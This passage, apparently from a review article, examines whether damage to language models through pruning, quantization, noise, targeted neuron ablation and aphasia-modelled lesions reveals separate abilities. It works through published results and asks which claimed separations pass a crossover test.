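Wang and Bagci re-examined 20 published studies of damage and related changes. They rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero, or compared tasks within one format. Of the 13 task rankings they could recompute, nine shrank, disappeared or reversed.

The table shows some of the clearest cases. Men and colleagues (2024), Gromov and colleagues (2025) and Shrestha and colleagues removed layers, while Li and colleagues (2024) and Marchisio and colleagues (2024) quantized models. Du and colleagues (2025) lengthened the prompt instead of damaging the weights, but their scores show the effect of guessing especially well. The table gives corrected losses as shares of the score above chance.

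| Study | Published claim | Corrected result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Mistral-7B loses 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 on MMLU | GSM8K loses 48 per cent, MMLU 70 per cent | The order reverses |
| Men and colleagues | Summarising collapses in 7-billion-weight models | In 13-billion-weight models, summarising loses 25–39 per cent, yes/no questions 55–61 per cent | The order reverses in the larger models |
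| Shrestha and colleagues | Models keep 81–91 per cent of their score on classification and 46–63 per cent on generation | The gap falls from 27–40 points to 6–25 | A smaller gap in the same direction |
| Li and colleagues | With 3-bit weights, GSM8K suffers more than MMLU | Losses of 42 and 38 per cent (7 billion weights), 34 and 17 (13 billion), 14 and 10 (70 billion) | A large gap only at 13 billion |
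| Marchisio and colleagues | Mathematics suffers most | The gap disappears in three of five settings | A gap in two settings |
| Gromov and colleagues | GSM8K falls from 50.0 to 10.6 per cent while MMLU holds | MMLU also holds when the model writes out its reasoning | The order stands |

In the first row, MMLU lost fewer points, but the model's original MMLU score was only about 29 points above guessing. The last row is stronger evidence for a difference between tasks, because the model wrote out its reasoning in both. The order that Liu and colleagues found within mathematics also survived correction. However, the multiple-choice science exam was the most damaged test in three of the five settings that Wang and Bagci checked.

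The corrected rankings may not be the true ones, because the share of the above-chance score lost is only one possible scale, and the earlier examples showed how another scale can reverse a difference between tasks. The recomputation does show that most of the published rankings depended on the choice of scale or format. The audit did not include Jin and colleagues' experiment, whose main comparison already used one format.

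Every order of loss that survives correction is still a single dissociation. A model can fail at trivia before it fails at answering questions from a passage, or at hard mathematics before easy mathematics, even when both tasks depend on the same resource.

### Exceptions that might be real dissociations

GPTQ, a quantization method, was the clearest exception to the shared order. The median correlation between different models' task orders was only 0.095 under GPTQ, compared with more than 0.92 under Wanda and SparseGPT. But each model's order under GPTQ correlated moderately to strongly with its own order under random damage (0.53 to 0.90).

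If two orders each had a correlation of 0.7 with a common order and otherwise differed by chance, they should correlate with each other at about 0.5. The observed correlation is much lower, so GPTQ may have affected different abilities in different models. But that correlation is based on six pairs of models, with three or four GPTQ settings per model and one run per setting. Comparing models also can't provide the crossover needed here, because different models may have different performance/resource curves. A better test would compare GPTQ with another kind of damage in copies of the same model.

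Tasks with long answers were another exception. Wang and Bagci gave four models word problems with written solutions, programming tasks, detailed instructions to follow, and requests to call a software function in the right form. They tested whether each task kept roughly the same place in the order of fragility under noise and under Wanda. Only 10 of 16 task-model combinations did, short of the 12 they had required. In three of the four models, the word problems became more fragile under Wanda.

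If such a change is real, some pair of doses should produce a crossover. Suppose word problems and science questions both have a fragility of 1 under noise, but word problems have a fragility of 2 under pruning.

| Damaged copy | Strength | Word problems | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Pruning | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The noisy copy is better at word problems and the pruned copy is better at science. The same reasoning applies to short answers, because some tasks can rank differently in two orders of loss even when the orders have a correlation of 0.90. A researcher could choose levels of noise and pruning like these for the tasks whose ranks differ most, then test the two copies on new questions.

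The position of the damage may matter too. As a control, Wang and Bagci removed consecutive layers near the end of a model instead of choosing layers at random. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting task order did not correlate with the order under noise (−0.04), while the random kinds of damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with each other. In two other models, the correlation with noise was about 0.5. Only three models had enough measurable tasks, so the planned test in five models failed. Still, all three results suggest that position matters, and Shrestha and colleagues found that the order of MMLU and GSM8K reversed in the same Qwen model when they changed which layers they removed.

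### Question answering that improves under compression

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, found no fixed order across model families. They measured, in nats, how improbable the words of a reference answer were under each model, rather than scoring answers as right or wrong. A rise of 1 nat per token means that the probability the model gives each token has fallen, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.

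Researchers deleted the smallest 30 per cent of the weights in a range of models and tested them on mathematics, programming and questions that required combining several facts. In Gemma-4-31B, question answering got worse by the most, with loss rising by 2.89 nats, compared with 0.68 for mathematics. In Qwen3-4B, question answering improved, with loss falling by 0.79 nats, while mathematics stayed the same. The next table shows how Qwen3-4B changes as more of its weights are deleted.

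| Weights kept (per cent) | Change in mathematics (nats) | Change in question answering (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| 60 | +0.15 | −1.76 |
| 40 | +5.00 | +1.37 |

Between the first two rows, mathematics gets worse and question answering gets better, while between the last two, both get worse. This is a reversed association, which Dunn and Kirsner proposed as evidence against a single process. Yet all three copies have the same kind of damage and differ only in its amount. More than one process may be involved even though a single quantity determines both scores, as in Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample.

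The improvement may also have little to do with answering questions. Suppose an intact model would word the answer differently from the reference, so it gives each token of the reference answer a probability of 0.001. A pruned model spreads its probability more evenly and gives each token 0.006. The measure improves by about 1.8 nats, but neither model is likely to write that answer. Cheng and colleagues checked four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B that had improved in this way, and none gave exactly correct answers more often.

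Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that pruning sometimes improved accuracy. It raised one model's score on questions with made-up passages by 9.7 per cent, perhaps because the model's weakened memories interfered less with its use of the passage. That wouldn't explain why another model improved by 3.5 per cent when the passages were true. A pruned model might copy the passage's wording more faithfully, which would raise its exact-match score.

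If these models had already become worse at recall, each would show a crossover with its intact original. But a single-resource account rules out a crossover only if having less of the resource never improves performance, and that assumption is in doubt here.

### What damage to the whole model can show

The shared order found by Wang and Bagci means that the strength of the damage alone can explain much of what happens to short answers. The abilities could still rely on different parts of the model. In the network that Bullinaria and Chater imagined, with separate units for multiplication and division, random damage nearly always impaired both. If a language model used separate sets of weights to recall facts and to read passages, random damage would likewise remove a similar share of each set. The two abilities would then decline together, at rates that depend on their margins, and the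 strength of the damage would be enough to describe both declines.

Using several methods of damage doesn't solve this problem if they all affect both sets in similar proportions. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights and deleting the smallest ones can do nearly the same harm inside the model, though the methods are quite different. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and measured how well each feature kept its original pattern of activity. At doses chosen so that the two methods had similar effects on text prediction, their damage to individual features had a rank correlation of 0.98.

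Features with low peak activity were the most likely to change, much as answers with small margins are the first to fail. Duan tested only two small models, so larger ones may behave differently. But if pruning and quantization usually affect the same features, comparing them is a poor substitute for Teuber's second lesion in a different place.

Text prediction can also be a poor measure of how much a model has been damaged. In Gemma-2-2B, rounding the weights to 7 bits improved prediction by 5.6 per cent while noticeably changing 19 per cent of the active features. Two damaged models that predict text equally well may therefore be damaged to different degrees.

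A reliable crossover between two kinds of untargeted damage would still be evidence against a single resource, but it would not identify the parts involved, because neither kind of damage has a particular location. Jin and colleagues came closer to locating them by pruning only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers of one model. Removing 60 per cent of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 14 per cent more than removing 60 per cent of the attention weights, while the two harmed the labelling of lists of numbers about equally. This is also a single dissociation. A crossover would require another task on which pruning the attention layers did more harm than pruning the feed-forward layers.

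## Targeted ablation: which claimed separations of abilities pass the crossover test

Targeted ablation makes it easier to look for the crossover that Jin and colleagues' results lack, because researchers can pick a set of components for each ability and disable each set in a separate copy of the model. Noise, pruning and quantization are less suited because they tend to remove abilities in a shared order.

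### What a fair two-lesion experiment needs

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model relies on different neurons for grammar and arithmetic. She picks the 1,000 neurons that seem most important for each, disables the grammar set in copy G and the arithmetic set in copy A, and tests both copies on both abilities. In a third copy, she disables random neurons until the overall damage is about the same. The scores below are invented.

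| Disabled neurons | Grammar (per cent) | Arithmetic (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 90 |
| Grammar neurons (copy G) | 71 | 86 |
| Arithmetic neurons (copy A) | 93 | 58 |
| Random neurons | 84 | 73 |

Copy A is better than copy G at grammar and worse at arithmetic, which is a crossover. Each targeted copy also forms a crossover with the random one. For instance, copy G is worse than the random copy at grammar but better at arithmetic. So a researcher who has found neurons for only one ability can still look for a crossover, as long as the random lesion does enough damage.

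The two targeted lesions don't have to be equally severe, but a large difference in severity can hide a crossover. If the arithmetic lesion were so mild that copy A scored 95 and 89, A would beat G on both tests, and the experiment would provide no evidence about whether the two abilities depend on separate neurons.

The researcher should also test the copies on tasks not used to choose the neurons. If the researcher chose neurons that affect whether the model writes "the keys are" or "the keys is", we would expect disabling them to disrupt that choice. It would be better evidence that the neurons serve grammar if disabling them also made the model worse at other kinds of grammar questions with different wording.

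### Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It tested whether language models divide their work as the human brain seems to, with different networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. The experiment covered six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks: eight in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning.

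Every task consisted of pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers. One pair asked for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A social pair asked how Ali feels after winning a competition, and after losing it. To find the neurons behind an answer, Han and colleagues gave each feed-forward neuron a score:

score = (activity on the original problem − activity on the altered problem) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer.

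The effect is how much the original answer's lead over the altered one grows per unit of the neuron's activity. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the altered one, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the lead, the neuron scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it doesn't respond to the change or has no influence on the answer.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then gave the model a different task and replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on the altered version of the new problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, and never tested a set of neurons on the task it came from.

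Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the average losses by domain.

| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
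| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 |

The same contrast appeared in all six models, which come from four families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. Losses within a domain ranged from 18.2 to 26.4 points, and losses across domains ranged from 2.1 to 3.8.

### Which pairs of domains cross

Two domains form a crossover only if ablating each domain's neurons harms that domain's tasks more than ablating the other domain's neurons does. Han and colleagues published averages over all the other domains instead of a figure for each pair, but these averages limit the possible values for each pair.

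Formal and social reasoning pass the crossover test, though the comparison on social scores is close. This assumes that no ablation improved another domain's scores. Ablating neurons from the other three domains lowered social scores by 3.72 points on average. Those neurons came from 37 tasks, 20 of them formal, so the formal neurons lowered social scores by at most 3.72 × 37/20, or about 6.9 points, even if the other neurons did no harm. Ablating the social neurons lowered social scores by 7.9 points. Formal scores fell by at most 3.7 points when social neurons were ablated, compared with 32.0 points for formal neurons.

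Language and every kind of reasoning pass the crossover test by a wide margin. Ablating language neurons could have lowered physical reasoning scores by at most about 2 points, compared with 16.0 for ablating physical reasoning neurons. Ablating physical reasoning neurons could have lowered language scores by at most 1.6 points, compared with 20.4 for ablating language neurons. Formal and physical reasoning also clearly pass the test against each other.

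Physical and social reasoning may not pass the crossover test. By the same calculation, ablating the physical neurons could have lowered social scores by as much as 15.3 points, nearly twice the loss from ablating the social neurons. The social results are also the least certain. The difference between losses within and outside the social domain was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146), so the narrow crossover between social and formal reasoning is weak evidence too.

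These limits are approximate because some models failed the entry requirement for some tasks. Averages over many ablated copies can also cross when no two copies do, because a few severe ablations can lower one average much more than another. The gaps between language and formal reasoning are far too large for this to plausibly explain them.

### Margins and replacement values

The intact models averaged between 81 per cent (physical reasoning) and 85 per cent (formal reasoning), so no domain was much harder than the rest. But domains with similar averages can still differ in their answer margins. Han and colleagues also kept only the problems that a model had answered correctly in both versions. An intact model therefore has a perfect score on these problems by construction, and that score doesn't show how large its margins were.

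Ablating the neurons associated with social reasoning lowered social reasoning by only 7.9 points, while ablating those associated with formal reasoning lowered formal reasoning by 32.0. Social reasoning might be less specialised, or the correct social answers might just have had a larger lead over the wrong ones before ablation. The crossovers don't depend on which explanation is right.

The replacement values push the model towards a particular wrong answer instead of just removing information. A neuron that normally helps to produce 101 for 86 + 15 now has its value from 86 + 16, which favours 102. The ablation can also miss shared neurons. A neuron that responds to the plus sign has the same activity in both problems, so replacing that activity changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

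The results from two blunter methods are therefore important. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the chosen neurons to their average activity or to zero. The first number in each cell is the loss on the domain's own tasks, and the second is the loss in other domains from ablating the same neurons.

| Domain | Altered problem | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
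| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Most of the original effect came from feeding the model misleading values. Formal reasoning fell 32.9 points with the altered values but only 6.2 when the same neurons were silenced. Language and formal reasoning still show a clear crossover under both blunter methods. Zeroing the social neurons, however, lowered social reasoning by only 1.5 points, which is too little to establish a crossover from these averages.

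Selectivity also depends on how many neurons the researchers replace. In the same model, replacing the top 0.05 per cent lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and by about 1.2 across domains. Replacing the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. So the few most influential neurons are quite specific to a domain, while the much larger set ranked below them contributes substantially to several. One would expect this if the domains share most of their mechanisms but differ in a small part of them, as in Chater's thought experiment.

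Han and colleagues do not report disabling random neurons. Disabling neurons from other domains partly serves as a control, because those neurons were equally numerous and disabling them did little harm. But that comparison doesn't show what would happen to the four domains after a random lesion that did as much total damage as a targeted one.

### Shared wording and narrow tasks

Tasks in the same domain also have similar formats and wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Neurons that respond to the template, or to words such as "surface" and "water", might affect performance on all seven without contributing to physical reasoning.

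To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can process the words but can't solve the problems. It got 77 per cent of the language pairs right, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in the other domains, where guessing would get 25 per cent. It scored below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions in a pair. GPT-2's most important neurons separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

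Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern in every model. But GPT-2 is a limited control, because it barely responded to the change between the two versions and the method can find only neurons that respond. A large model might respond to the change and still group the tasks partly by their wording.

As a second check, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts directly. They sorted the 46 tasks into four groups by the neurons they shared, and the groups matched the four domains well (0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). When they sorted the tasks by text similarity instead, the best of four measures reached only 0.39. When they held that measure constant, two tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than two from different domains, although the difference was smaller than when they held any of the other three constant. Both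 checks concern which neurons the tasks share, and neither repeats the ablations on tasks with matched wording.

The names of the domains may be too broad as well. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural. Of the 56 ordered pairs of language tasks, 20 involve only those five. If accuracy fell by about 57 points on those 20 pairs and not at all on the rest, the average loss would still be 20.4 points. The "language neurons" might then do something much narrower than their name suggests, such as tracking whether a word is singular or plural. Results for individual tasks, and for new kinds of grammar question, would settle this better than the domain average.

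According to Han and colleagues, an earlier search for such neurons, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), borrowed a technique that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. The technique picks out neurons that are more active in one condition than in another. The neurons it selected for language mattered for language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

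Neurons whose loss harms language provide only half of the evidence needed for a crossover. The difference in method may partly explain why Han and colleagues got a clearer result, because a neuron can be very active during a reasoning problem without influencing the answer.

### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Other researchers have looked for opposite deficits by imitating two kinds of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful, ungrammatical phrases but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Lesions that reproduced both patterns in one model would seem ideal for a crossover test.

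*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* used two models, OLMo, an ordinary model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. It trained copies of both on transcripts of patients with each type of aphasia and identified the components that contributed most to the learning. It then disabled up to 2 per cent of those components in the original models and tested them with a text version of a clinical test that covers spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming.

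Disabling the chosen components lowered the score more than disabling the same number of random ones, so the selection method was better than chance at finding important components. But the paper combines the four parts of the test into one score out of 100, and a crossover requires at least two scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion eventually lowered the score further than the Broca lesion, but this could be simply because it was more severe. In OLMo, the two lesions ended at similar scores. Separate scores might show that the Broca lesion harmed speech more and the Wernicke lesion harmed comprehension more, or that both did the same harm to every part of the test.

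The way of choosing components is also doubtful, because a component that changes a lot while a model learns to imitate a patient may not be one whose loss would make the model speak like that patient. An actor, for example, may use the same vocal muscles to imitate a stammer as to speak normally.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* chose attention heads by the effect of disabling them. It first disabled each head alone while the model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a classifier judged how much the result resembled each type of aphasia. It then disabled heads together, starting with the most effective, until the classifier gave the target type a probability above one half, and restored any that did not need to be disabled. Across 11 models and the two prompts, this produced Broca-like speech in 15 of 22 cases and Wernicke-like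 speech in 17.

In the median case, the two types of lesion shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller set, and across all cases the overlap was three times what chance would give. When disabling a head made the output more Broca-like, it usually made the output more Wernicke-like too.

The damaged models showed the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers to new prompts. They were still impaired, getting a median of four out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. But the distinction between the two types did not carry over from the answers that the researchers had used to select the heads. A search through combinations of hundreds of heads can find a set that produces almost any style in a single answer.

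The same researchers had more success with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to an intact model's internal activity. They derived one pattern from transcripts of Broca's aphasia and another from transcripts of Wernicke's aphasia. On new prompts, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of the 76 answers produced with the Broca pattern as Broca-like, and 9 as Wernicke-like. Of the 77 answers produced with the Wernicke pattern, at least one expert labelled 13 as Broca-like and 44 as Wernicke-like.

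Those results show the reversal expected of a crossover, but they aren't evidence for two separate abilities. Each expert had to choose one label per answer, so an answer that moved towards one type moved away from the other. A single scale running from halting to rambling speech would be enough to produce the reversal. Also, steering doesn't reduce a resource, so the proof about crossovers doesn't apply.

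Roll and colleagues matched their lesions more closely. They zeroed the same share of weights in either the attention or the feed-forward matrices of the same layer in the same model, then used another language model to check the outputs for symptoms of aphasia. The two kinds of damage were almost equally harmful overall. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 per cent of outputs after attention damage and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward damage. Feed-forward damage more often made the meaning unclear or took the output off topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and on the sounds of words, as reflected in spelling.

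The differences were small. The largest shift towards feed-forward damage was 2.2 percentage points, for unclear meaning. The differences remained when Roll and colleagues matched outputs for length or total number of symptoms, although they acknowledge that they couldn't match the effect of the damage perfectly in every model and layer.

Depth also seemed to matter. Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency after damage somewhat past the middle. Severity alone might explain this apparent crossover in symptom frequency if early layers are simply more important, as Roll and colleagues found, because a symptom can become rarer as damage gets worse. For example, a mildly damaged model might restart its sentences, while a severely damaged one that prints only full stops has no sentences to restart. Measuring accuracy on separate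 tests of grammar and fluency, at several doses in each place, would avoid this problem.

### Reading and writing from one output

People can lose the ability to read but still write, or the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, looked for a similar separation in language models by disabling one attention head, attention sublayer or feed-forward sublayer at a time. "Reading" meant giving the correct word a higher probability than one competitor, and "writing" meant giving it the highest probability of all possible words.

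By these definitions, a model that can write a one-token word can also read it, because a word that outscores every other token in the vocabulary also outscores any single competitor. So no model can show preserved writing with lost reading on the same words. Two damaged copies could still show a crossover, for example if one reads 90 per cent of the words and writes 40 per cent, while the other reads 80 per cent and writes 60 per cent.

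To compare lesions of similar severity, Saldaña Ulloa measured how far each one changed the model's probabilities for the next token. This measure doesn't favour reading or writing, so it matches lesions better than counting components does. It would also work for matching the random lesions in a two-lesion experiment.

Comparing damage to reading with damage to writing was much harder. Saldaña Ulloa put both on a common scale and subtracted one from the other, but a few lesions did far more damage than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest loss in writing was more than 100 times the median. Three versions of the resulting index correlated with the total size of the lesion at between −0.88 and −0.97, so the lesions classed as selective were mainly those that had damaged the model most.

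Replacing the losses with ranks removed this bias but created another problem. The difference between two ranks was scaled to run from −1 to 1, and among several hundred components chance alone could produce a difference of 0.96. A real effect could exceed that by at most 0.04, so Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the index.

A second statistic seemed to show that lesions harmed reading and writing together even when severity was held constant, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 in three models. To see what went wrong, let *a* be the log-probability of the correct word, *b* that of the competitor and *c* that of the model's top choice. Then

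reading score = *a* − *b*,

writing score = *a* − *c*.

If another word is already the top choice and a lesion lowers only *a* by 1, both scores fall by 1. Changes in *a* accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in writing losses and 57 per cent in reading losses. Without the shared term, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this statistic too.

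A crossover would avoid the first problem because it doesn't involve subtracting one score from the other. The shared term moves both scores in the same direction, so it would make a crossover harder to find. But even a clear crossover would be weak evidence about reading and writing, because it might mean only that one intervention had raised the probability of the chosen competitor while the other had raised the probability of some third word. Better tests would have to measure the two abilities with outputs that are less closely tied.

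### Repair by the rest of the network

When researchers disable part of a model, the remaining components can compensate immediately. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve "Mary" from earlier in the sentence and raise its score relative to "John", while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it.

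Gupta and colleagues disabled retrieval heads in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and compared the heads' lost contribution with the actual fall in the answer's lead. They measured both in logits, the model's raw scores for each token. A difference of 1 logit between two names equals a difference of 1 in log-probability, the unit of the answer margin.

When the lost contribution was 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered all of it and ended with a lead about 0.05 logits larger than before. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was still missing. Small models had stronger suppression than large ones, and it weakened when there was less signal to suppress. The net response of their other attention heads also made up more of the loss.

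In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues prevented the repair by holding the main compensating heads at their activity from before the damage. The lost contribution was about 0.8 logits in both models below.

| Model | Fall in lead with repair (logits) | Fall with repair blocked (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | −0.07 (a small rise) | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.58 | 1.02 |

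Anyone who looked only at the smaller model's output would conclude that the disabled heads had nothing to do with the task. Similarly, a task may seem spared in a two-lesion experiment because other components compensated for the loss of an important one. If the two tasks have different backup components, this compensation could even create a crossover, as in Chater's example of writing and picking fruit.

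This affects how to read the small losses across domains in Han and colleagues' experiment. Some neurons might serve both arithmetic and physical reasoning while only one of the two has a backup. Gupta and colleagues found less repair in large models, which makes this less likely in models of 24 billion parameters or more. But they studied only one task, disabled attention heads instead of feed-forward neurons, and tested no model above 12 billion parameters. Repeating the ablations with the compensating components held at their normal activity would test this directly. If the crossover between language and formal reasoning survived, backups would be a much less plausible explanation.

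### The claims compared

| Claim | Controls | Crossover? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and each kind of reasoning use different neurons (Han and colleagues) | Similar intact accuracy, equal numbers of neurons, new tasks; no random neurons | Yes, by a wide margin in the domain averages | Different neurons have the most influence on the answers; most of the machinery could still be shared |
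| Formal and physical reasoning use different neurons (Han and colleagues) | As above | Yes | The same, with more harm across domains |
| Social reasoning uses different neurons from formal and physical reasoning (Han and colleagues) | As above | Narrow for formal reasoning, undecided for physical | Weak evidence; the social effects were not significant |
| Different components underlie Broca-like and Wernicke-like deficits (*Component-Level Lesioning*) | Equal numbers of random components; severity not matched | One combined score can't show it | The chosen components matter more than random ones |
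| Different attention heads underlie the two deficits (*Language Impairment as a Lens*) | New prompts and other search methods; severity not matched | No, the types disappear on new prompts | General damage to language |
| Attention and feed-forward damage cause different symptoms (Roll and colleagues) | Same model, layer and share of weights; checks on output length and number of symptoms | Opposite tendencies in symptoms, but not in task scores | Small differences in the kinds of error |
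| Damage affects reading and writing separately or together (Saldaña Ulloa) | Severity matched by change in output probabilities | No valid test | No conclusion about separate abilities; both statistics withdrawn |
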